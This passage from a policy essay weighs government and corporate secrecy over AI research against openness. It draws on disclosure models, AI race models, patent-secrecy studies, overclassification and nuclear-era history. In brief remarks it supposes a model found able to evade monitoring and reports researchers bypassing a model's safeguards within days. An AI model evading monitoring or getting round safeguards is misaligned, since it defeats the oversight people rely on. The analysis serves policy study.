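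Software flaws are usually close to the first case. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, so security researchers commonly warn a program's maker first and publish later. Physical and social weaknesses take longer to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

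Engineers already have replacements for some widely used ciphers, but finding and changing every device that uses an old one can take years. Briefly keeping a new method of breaking a cipher secret could protect the few systems that operators can change quickly. For the rest, an early public warning probably matters more than a few extra months of secrecy.

### What defenders lose

A restriction also keeps useful knowledge from people who would have used it for protection. Commey compares four policies for releasing a dangerous but useful model: controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The model scores each policy by its total effect on social welfare:

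W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

At each moment t, b(t) is the benefit of wider access, including privacy and competition, and H(t) is the expected harm. The harm includes misuse by opportunists and grows when attackers gain capability relative to defenders. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later effects. I is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, for instance because no one can recall published weights.

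The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with a capability than ordinary defenders have, if the adversaries can get a substitute faster. With Commey's illustrative numbers, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of getting a substitute within a year, through theft, a foreign release or its own work, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Release would therefore equip the 50 percent of defenders, but only 39 percent of adversaries, who would otherwise still lack the capability after a year. It would also equip nearly all the opportunists, who have little chance of getting a substitute.

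That last group can reverse the conclusion. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimally restricted weights in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 32 percent of combinations when the ranges were wider and only 8 percent when they were narrower. Assuming faster adversaries strengthened the case for release, and assuming more opportunistic misuse favored control.

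An open-weight release reaches defenders on the same day as attackers, so it shortens the wait for both and doesn't by itself put attackers ahead. The three-month lag of open-weight models is therefore a weaker argument for release than it might seem, even though Commey's typical adversary needs about a year to get a substitute. Theft and private deals do put attackers ahead, because hospitals and small software teams don't steal weights. To defend a restriction using Commey's model, a government would need to know how quickly a hostile service could steal the weights and how many small defenders would have used them, and neither figure is public.

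Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that when AI research could be misused, publishing it harms security in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They wrote in 2020, when the main worries were fake text and voices. The models that have caused the most concern in 2026 find software flaws, which are easier to patch, so defenders may now gain more from openness than Shevlane and Dafoe expected. Their analysis also leaves out the wider benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth.

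### Secrecy between rival developers

Another argument for secrecy, apart from the danger of attackers using the research, is that competitors might all build something dangerous because each is afraid of losing. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing algorithms and code brings competitors closer together, and that a close race takes away the leader's chance to pause. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. It can take those months and still lead if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is one month behind, pausing would give the lead to someone who may be less careful.

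Bostrom acknowledges that a long lead protected by secrecy has a political drawback, because it makes a small group more likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. He favors openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals, since neither does much to help a competitor build a more capable system.

Hiding how to build a model is different from hiding how good it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) deals with the second. In the paper's mathematical model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival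 wins safely, where e measures enmity.

Suppose µ = 2 and two rivals have e = 1, so each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, and the average risk is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to full safety, and the average risk rises to 42 percent.

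Two examples explain the increase. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25 percent. If it learns that the rival is at 1.2, it cuts its safety to 0.3, because with any more it could lose to a rival that took no precautions, and the risk rises to 70 percent. If it learns that the rival is only at 0.4, it can choose full safety and still win. Knowing the rival's capability makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer, and with these numbers the added danger outweighs the added safety.

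The result depends on the values of e and µ. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything, so openness is safer. The zero-risk case also has little practical use now. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be, but frontier laboratories today know far more about what their models can do.

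A further weakness is that the highest score always wins, as if luck played no part in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, correct this by giving each side a chance of winning that depends on its performance k:

P(A wins) = e^(m·k_A) / (e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners does little to improve a country's chance of winning, and countries that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

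Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when developers can predict their progress. Developers may be able to do that when they train ever larger models with known methods, but an unexpected insight could still let a weaker laboratory win.

The researchers illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge could also start a race, as it did when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

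Secrecy creates another problem when rivals would rather stop, because a laboratory that hides its research also hides the fact that it has stopped. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. Each would stop if its rivals stopped, but none can see clearly that the others would too, so the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to quit.

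Uncertainty about the technology itself may have the opposite effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which countries are more likely to race if they are certain superintelligence is possible, while moderate doubt leaves more room for a pause. A government that wants a pause might therefore hide a breakthrough. But it would have to open its data centers to inspectors to prove that it had stopped looking for the next one, and they might find the breakthrough it had hidden.

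Safety warnings pose a similar conflict, because disclosing that a model is dangerous also reveals that its developer has built a powerful one. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves but also helps a competitor estimate how far the laboratory has advanced. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose the most if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

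Paying laboratories to report makes the conflict sharper. Suppose 60 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the competitor speeds up only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the laboratory issuing the warning is advanced. Suppose also that an advanced laboratory loses two units if the competitor speeds up, any other laboratory loses one, and the cost of reporting varies between zero and five. In Ding's equations, raising the total benefit of reporting from one unit to two doubles the share of laboratories that report, from 10 to 20 percent of advanced laboratories and from 15 to 30 percent of the others. It also doubles the chance that the competitor speeds up after each warning, from 25 to 50 percent. With twice as many warnings, each twice as likely to cause a speedup, speedups become four times as common.

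A laboratory's voluntary warnings sometimes speed up a rival, but they still reduce the overall risk of an accident if its only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the speedup to do more harm than the warning prevented. Outside payments can weaken this guarantee, because a laboratory may then report for the money.

The evidence that rivals react this way is thin. Ding cites Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, but concedes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, is a better example. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

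Ding also finds that offering a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the chance that each public warning speeds up a rival, because some advanced laboratories use the confidential channel instead. The NSA reportedly wants a first look at code-breaking discoveries, and this arrangement could serve as such a channel if the agency passed each warning on to the people who maintain the affected systems.

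## What secrecy costs science, safety and oversight

A government that hides a result from its rivals also hides it from scientists who could build on it, engineers who could find its flaws, and the judges and legislators who are supposed to check the government's decisions. Researchers have measured the harm to science, mostly by studying patents, much better than the harm to safety or oversight.

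### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US patent office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, about one in every 25 filed. It canceled most of the orders on November 30, 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, treated this episode as a natural experiment, a real event that sorts inventions into groups a researcher can compare. The orders fell mostly on fields with military uses. Of the cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945 that became patents, 45 percent had been under an order.

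Gross found that a company was 27 percentage points less likely to file patents in a technology in 1946–50 if all of its wartime applications in that technology had become secret than if almost none had. This estimate allows for the company's record in the early 1930s. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was 67 points. Companies that held research contracts with the government's wartime science agency showed no clear effect, perhaps because they still had a customer.

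Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret inventions to find out whether other inventors had built on them. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so he could not simply compare them with ordinary patents. He relied on the mass cancellation, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 had usually stayed secret for years longer than one filed in 1945, and compared secret patents from each year with other patents of the same age and type. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret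 patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret patent. The gap then faded, so inventors apparently returned to these lines of work after a delay.

The policy also kept the technology out of public view. Once the orders ended in 1945, words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books. This is only weak evidence about whether foreign spies had already learned the secrets.

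A fall in patenting doesn't prove a fall in inventing, since companies could have kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks research did fall, because small companies reacted most. If only legal strategy had changed, he would expect large companies to have reacted most. He can't say how much the whole economy lost. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

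### Secret patents in peacetime

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, using patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They wanted to know what happened while an invention was still secret, when nobody could cite it. Their solution was to look at the older patents on which the secret invention had built.

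Suppose that in 1990 an engineer improves on a 1985 radar patent, and the government keeps the improvement secret. Other inventors can still cite the 1985 patent. But if the improvement would have drawn more people into that line of work, the 1985 patent should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose improvement was published.

The researchers found 505 older patents that had led to an invention kept secret for at least three years. They matched these with 1,244 patents of the same age and technical class that had received the same number of citations up to that point. While the secrecy orders were in force, the first group received 1.35 fewer citations per patent on average. The researchers call this a drop of about 40 percent, measured against the average for both groups together. The drop is 36 percent when measured against the comparison group alone and 29 percent in a statistical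 model better suited to counts, so "about a third" is a safer summary. The lost citations had not come back five years after the secret inventions were published.

Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as one would expect if secrecy caused the drop. At the time, the patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, which usually took about two years, so a short order didn't delay publication.

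Citations from other organizations fell even more than those from defense contractors, who might have learned to avoid the patent office. The effect was clear only among inventors more than 500 kilometers away, perhaps because those nearby already knew about the work. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues could not observe inventions that nobody tried to patent, and they warn that their results may not apply to secrecy that companies choose themselves.

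### How far patents can stand in for AI research

Both studies compare secrecy with publication, but frontier laboratories often wouldn't publish their work even without a government order. If a company already keeps a training method as a trade secret, an order does little further harm to other scientists. The patent results apply better to research that would otherwise have been published, such as university work or the attacks on ciphers that Anthropic published in July 2026.

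AI research also moves much faster. Researchers often post a paper as soon as they finish it, and others may use it within weeks, so a three-month hold is a real delay. But a competitor is more likely to rediscover a hidden AI method than a hidden radar component. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The wartime contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to their patents. A pause on code-breaking research that lets cleared companies exchange results might therefore do less damage than one that isolates each team, although university researchers outside the arrangement would still lose access to those results.

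The patent studies are good evidence that forced secrecy slows later research. They don't support any particular percentage for AI.

### Dangers that secrecy hides

Secrecy can make a project more dangerous by keeping warnings from the people who need them. During the project to build the first atomic bombs, the Army did not tell workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what they were making. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from the Los Alamos laboratory and found workers handling uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to deal with the problem, later recalled insisting that the staff could not run the plant safely unless they understood the danger, and the Army let him explain it to them.

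The same thing could happen at an AI company. If a cleared team learned from a secret test that a model could evade a type of monitoring, secrecy rules might bar the team from telling the engineers who rely on that monitoring.

Outsiders also find flaws that insiders miss. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft by Swire, examines when hiding a defense makes it stronger. Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but if intruders can return and tell each other where it is, hiding it soon achieves nothing. Hiding it also deprives the owner of advice from outside experts, who might have suggested a better defense.

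Attackers can probe most software repeatedly and share what they learn, so Swire concludes that openness usually helps computer security more than it helps physical security. He makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar can visit a house several times without noticing a hidden camera. He also argues that government agencies tend to hide more than is good for society because they face no competition. Clearances and classification, in his view, are generally a poor fit for civilian computer security.

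Secrecy does little to protect the safeguards on a public AI model, because users can easily test them and share any bypass they find. AI agents can now make thousands of attempts, and researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days. A company has good reason to hide how it monitors for misuse, since that knowledge could help people avoid detection. Keeping an unreleased model's weaknesses secret may work until the release, because outsiders can't probe the model, but it also means nobody outside will have helped to fix them.

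### Cutting leaders off from criticism

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the failed attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put nuclear energy under international control. According to Hatz's summary, it argues that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. The paper's abstract is more cautious, calling the role of secrecy "important, and perhaps harmful".

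In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the United States had far fewer usable atomic bombs than Truman had assumed. The number was so secret that the written report left a blank for it, and Lilienthal told him the number aloud. Many officials had been planning for war, or negotiating over the bomb, without knowing how many there were.

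Nobody can tell whether better-informed officials would have reached an agreement. Hatz lists Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics among the other reasons the talks failed. The case is better evidence that secrecy leads to poor decisions than that it made the talks fail.

The loss of trust matters for AI because rivals sometimes benefit from each other's safety measures. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says this was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

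AI safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful, and testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons involves information that no government wants to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared technical protocols and methods of verifying agreements may be the most suitable subjects for joint work between countries. Secrecy rules that covered those subjects would make it harder to negotiate restrictions on dangerous AI, and such restrictions might reduce the need for secrecy.

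### What cleared reviewers can do

A government can reply that it can have secret work checked without publishing it, by giving clearances to outside experts. In 1993 the NSA let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, the classified cipher in the Clipper Chip. They reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. Their judgment held up after the agency published the cipher in 1998. Academics soon found attacks on slightly weakened versions, but none that made the full cipher practical to break.

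But the panel's report covered only the cipher, and the flaw Matt Blaze found in 1994 was in the mechanism meant to give the government access to messages encrypted by the chip. Blaze was not on the panel. He found the flaw by experimenting with a device that used the system.

Reviewers with security clearances can do well when given a well-defined question. They are less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about, because there are few of them and the agency chooses what they see. They also can't publish their reasoning for others to check. For AI, a panel of cleared reviewers could probably judge whether a secret hacking test is fair or whether a laboratory protects its model weights properly. It would be a weaker substitute for the many researchers who look for unexpected behavior once a model is public.

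### Overclassification

Officials overclassify when they mark information secret without a good reason, or at too high a level. They have an incentive to do so because they can lose their careers for revealing a real secret but rarely suffer for hiding a harmless fact. The wartime patent program's rules also favored secrecy. Any one of four agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one early. Gross quotes an official who wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place.

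In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan unanimously concluded that the government kept too many secrets and protected the important ones poorly. It treated secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public can't see. It also warned that people stop respecting classification when they see it used for trivial things. The commission wanted Congress to pass a law setting out the principles of classification and requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, but Congress did not do so.

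The official figures measure the system's size, but not how much of it is unnecessary. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, gives the government's count of classification decisions for fiscal year 2016, and infoDOCKET (2018) gives the government's estimate of the annual cost, taken from the next year's report. The most recent figures are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

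| Measure | Fiscal year | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| New decisions to classify something | 2016 | 39,240 |
| Decisions to mark material because it repeats classified information | 2016 | 55,206,368 |
| Estimated annual cost of the system | 2017 | More than $18.39 billion |
| Officials with delegated power to make new classification decisions | 2024 | 1,661 |
| Classified documents with errors, in a sample of 161 | 2024 | 34 percent |

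In 2016, there were about 1,400 decisions to repeat an existing classification for every decision to make a new one. A poor new classification can therefore spread widely, and AI systems that summarize classified files could spread it faster.

The most common mistake behind the 34 percent error rate was failing to list the sources for a marking, so the rate doesn't measure overclassification. The sample also came from only five agencies. The office's more revealing finding is that several officials with the power to classify had not used it in more than a decade. The office believes many of the people with this power don't need it.

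The government no longer gives a reliable figure for the cost of secrecy. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office doesn't know whether spending really changed that much or agencies counted it differently.

Overclassification can also harm security directly. In an earlier report quoted by Federal News Network, the office warned that overclassification makes it harder to share what people need to know to deal with a threat. Engineers replacing a weak cipher, for example, might not get the information they need, since many of them work for hospitals, banks and small software companies and have no clearance.

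Declassification often comes too late to repair the damage done by secrecy. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board complains that 17 interview transcripts from the commission on the September 11 attacks were still classified more than two decades later, against the commission's wishes. The board can recommend declassification but cannot order it. After a similar delay, the records of a secret AI test would be useful only for history.

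### Courts and legislators

Judges can inspect secret documents in private, but they often rely on the government's account of the danger of releasing them. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, which no judge had read. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case, partly because details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time.

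An AI case would be harder for a judge to assess. The government might argue that a rival could learn from one test result which methods work, and the judge would need a security-cleared independent expert to evaluate that claim. If the government also withholds the rules, as it has with the framework for testing new models, people affected by a decision may not know what to challenge.

Legislators can hold hearings and cut budgets, but they first have to know what to ask about. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wasteful military spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it belonged to a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. The plant was built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in 1945.

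Members of Congress's intelligence committees now receive classified briefings, which is an improvement, but a member who learns of a problem may be unable to tell voters. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew from his briefings that this was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

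These examples show that a briefing is a weak check if the people who receive it can't consult outside experts or disagree publicly. They don't prove that secret oversight always fails, since its successes are likely to stay secret too.

### The exclusion of foreign researchers

A clearance rule for AI research would exclude many people who already do the work. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China, 37 percent in the United States and the rest elsewhere. These figures are four years old and probably overstate how many researchers a clearance rule would exclude, because some who studied abroad have since become American citizens. No frontier laboratory is known to publish the nationalities of its staff.

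Clearances would exclude more people than export controls do. Under the rule the NSA is reportedly considering, a cryptographer with a green card could lose access to a project that export law lets them work on today.

AI safety would suffer too. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety than any other country since 2017, although most such papers have no foreign co-author. The export order of June 2026 disrupted cross-border safety work when it interrupted the British AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's models.

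Research from a rival country can be valuable. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks by letting information skip over layers. The transformer, the design behind most leading language models, uses the same idea. American companies got it for free because the team published it.

The best evidence on how losing contact with foreign colleagues affects scientists comes from the First World War, which split them into two hostile camps. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists whose fields had relied on research from the other camp with those whose fields had relied on research at home. After 1914, the scientists who lost access to foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The war disrupted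 much else, but comparing fields helps separate the effect of losing foreign research from the war's other effects.

Excluding scientists can also send their talent to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile development. Excluding him gave China his expertise, although officials could reasonably worry about what a foreign scientist might take home.

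## Past events that tightened or loosened research secrecy

Qian Xuesen lost his security clearance in June 1950, four months after British police arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. American officials had separate suspicions about Qian, so the timing is weak evidence that Fuchs's arrest caused the decision. Claims that a spy scandal or an attack led to a secrecy rule likewise need more evidence than the order of events.

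### When an event counts as a cause

A trigger is an event that helps explain why a government later tightened or loosened its secrecy rules. The best evidence that an event mattered is that the government had been stuck, or moving the other way, until it happened. The case is stronger if decision-makers cited the event at the time and if the new rule addressed something the event had revealed.

Thomas Birkland studies "potential focusing events", which are shocks that may lead to policy change. As quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defines these as events that are sudden, fairly rare, harmful or threatening to a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Many disasters bring attention without change, and Birkland (1998) found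 in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that after an event, interest groups often try to contain an issue as well as expand it. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, warn that a new law doesn't prove that officials learned anything, since many laws just send more money to existing programs.

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 while arguing that policy changes when officials are worried about a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the political mood is favorable. These conditions rarely coincide, and the "window" when they do soon closes. An event may worry officials, but someone must already have prepared the solution. The account's weakness is that it is hard to disprove, because a historian can nearly always find somebody who wanted a new law before it passed.

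The economist Robert Higgs, a critic of big government, argues in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009) that government grows in size and power during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis. He calls this a ratchet. He also argues that officials use the crisis to adopt plans that opponents had blocked. Secrecy is a small part of government's overall size and power, but his argument implies an easily tested prediction that secrecy rules from an emergency should at least partly survive it.

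### The spy scandal of 1946

Senator McMahon's December 1945 bill would have ended the Army's wartime secrecy for basic nuclear science. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed the bill partly because he thought its security provisions were weak.

In September 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk in Ottawa, defected and exposed a spy ring in Canada. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the American, British and Canadian leaders knew about the ring when they met that November but still called for continued scientific exchanges. The public found out in February 1946. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that Groves himself leaked the story. He wasn't very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the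 news hurt the campaign against secrecy.

In April the Senate committee added the category of restricted data to the bill. The section on information, originally titled "Dissemination of Information", became "Control of Information". In June the House added a requirement that the FBI investigate everyone with access to restricted data, and raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death. Truman signed the bill in August.

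There is good evidence that the scandal mattered. A bill that favored openness changed direction within about two months of the news, and Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, credits the spy scare with changing the minds of McMahon and his colleagues. Other causes contributed, as the scientists' lobby was losing energy and mainly wanted to keep the military from taking charge. Quist stresses that the act continued the strict controls of the wartime project, so the scandal's main effect was to stop Congress from relaxing existing secrecy.

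A more serious discovery later that year had no such effect. In December, an Army codebreaker, Meredith Gardner, decrypted a wartime Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, which suggested that spies had reached the bomb laboratory. The government kept the discovery extremely secret. The contrast supports Birkland's point that an event has to become public to have this kind of effect.

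A shock doesn't determine which policy people choose in response. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that a United Nations agency control the world's uranium and inspect nuclear plants, a plan that relied on guarding materials instead of information. The plan failed, and the secrecy law remained in force. Hatz reports that several scholars see these years as a brief period when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed extreme.

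Restricted data is still a legal category 80 years later, which is the best evidence in this section for Higgs's argument. The category has even outlasted the assumptions behind it. Wellerstein explains that the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave little thought to secrets produced by private researchers, because the act gave the government a monopoly over most nuclear technology. That monopoly ended within a decade.

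### The Soviet bomb and Klaus Fuchs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it in September. The news was sudden and frightening, but it is hard to find a secrecy rule that changed because of it. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a top-secret meeting where members of Congress discussed the Soviet test and adjourned without deciding to increase security. The United States responded mainly by pursuing the hydrogen bomb, which existing law already kept secret.

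Since January 1948, an informal agreement had allowed Britain to receive some American technical information. When the American monopoly ended, Britain saw this as a reason to share more and pressed for full collaboration. In February 1950, British police arrested Fuchs, who by then ran theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research center, after decrypted Soviet cables had led investigators to him. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the talks with Britain and Canada went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time" (quoted in Brown).

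Fuchs's arrest probably ended an already small chance of closer nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain. *What's the context* (2020), a British government history article, says American reluctance to share nuclear knowledge had strained cooperation before the arrest. Further scandals hardened the American position. The physicist Bruno Pontecorvo defected to the Soviet Union in October 1950, and Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, followed in 1951. A policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* told officials to assume that atomic information given to allies would leak to the Soviet Union at a very high rate.

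The spy cases also led to one disclosure. The government had planned never to declassify implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. In 1951 it released the basic idea so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

### Sputnik

The freeze on sharing weapons information with Britain lasted until after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. Three weeks later, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, issued a joint statement in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that American and allied scientists could work together (The American Presidency Project, *Declaration of Common Purpose*, 1957). In his *State of the Union Address* (1958), Eisenhower called it wasteful for allies to solve problems their friends had already solved, and said the task would be hard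 enough "without handcuffs of our own making".

Congress passed the amendment, and Eisenhower signed it on July 2, 1958. The United States and Britain signed an agreement the next day, and by the end of August their experts had met in Washington to exchange weapons information, according to the State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*. The agreement is still in force.

Eisenhower had believed for years that the law was too strict, but his adviser on atomic affairs, Lewis Strauss, had been less willing to share. According to an October 1957 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, The New York Times wrote that the administration had decided to fight for the change "with the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik". This is good contemporary evidence that Sputnik was a cause, and it fits Kingdon's account of an event helping a policy that officials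 already wanted.

Besides Sputnik, another reason was that Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb designs in 1957 and 1958, which gave it something to trade. The amended law let the US government share weapon designs only with allies that had made substantial progress on their own. Other allies got more limited agreements.

The new law did not change secrecy at home. In the late 1950s, a Senate subcommittee asked America's living Nobel laureates in science whether unnecessary secrecy was holding research back. Time's *Science Prizewinners on Secrecy* reports that 17 replied and their consensus was yes.

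### Alarm over Soviet acquisition of technology

The next tightening was gradual. The United States and the Soviet bloc expanded trade and scientific exchanges in the 1970s, and by 1980 American officials worried that technology was leaking through both. In 1981 a Soviet intelligence officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave France thousands of documents about the theft of Western technology, and France told President Reagan. The public didn't know about Vetrov, but it did hear the CIA's conclusion that Soviet and East European spies were acquiring enough technology to threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) relayed that conclusion to Congress.

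Unclassified university research had been open in practice. In September 1981 the State Department wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota to restrict what a foreign visitor could do there, and it tried to do the same with visitors at MIT. Physics Today reported in 1987 that the government then used export rules and a new amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended.

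In January 1982 Admiral Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, spoke publicly about the tension between science and national security. The National Academies set up a panel to study it, led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a substantial amount of American technology, but found that "very little" of the problem came from open scientific communication (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*).

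A subpanel with access to intelligence also saw little evidence that open science had contributed much to past losses of military technology. But it warned that Soviet bloc services were trying harder to get basic technology from universities, so past losses might be a poor guide to future ones. The panel therefore accepted some limits on unclassified work in a few narrow areas.

Reagan's 1985 directive favored openness more than the panel had, because it made classification the normal way to control federally funded basic research. No sudden event preceded it. The panel had supplied the evidence three years earlier, and scientific societies had been protesting the conference restrictions. Birkland's account therefore explains little here, and Kingdon's does better. But the government still wanted to control unclassified information. In 1984 Reagan had signed a directive warning that unclassified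 facts can reveal secrets when combined.

Higgs's prediction fails in this case. The conference restrictions lasted only a few years, and the policy that replaced them still appears to be in force. Higgs could reasonably reply that fear of technology theft never became a full emergency.

### Declassification after the Cold War

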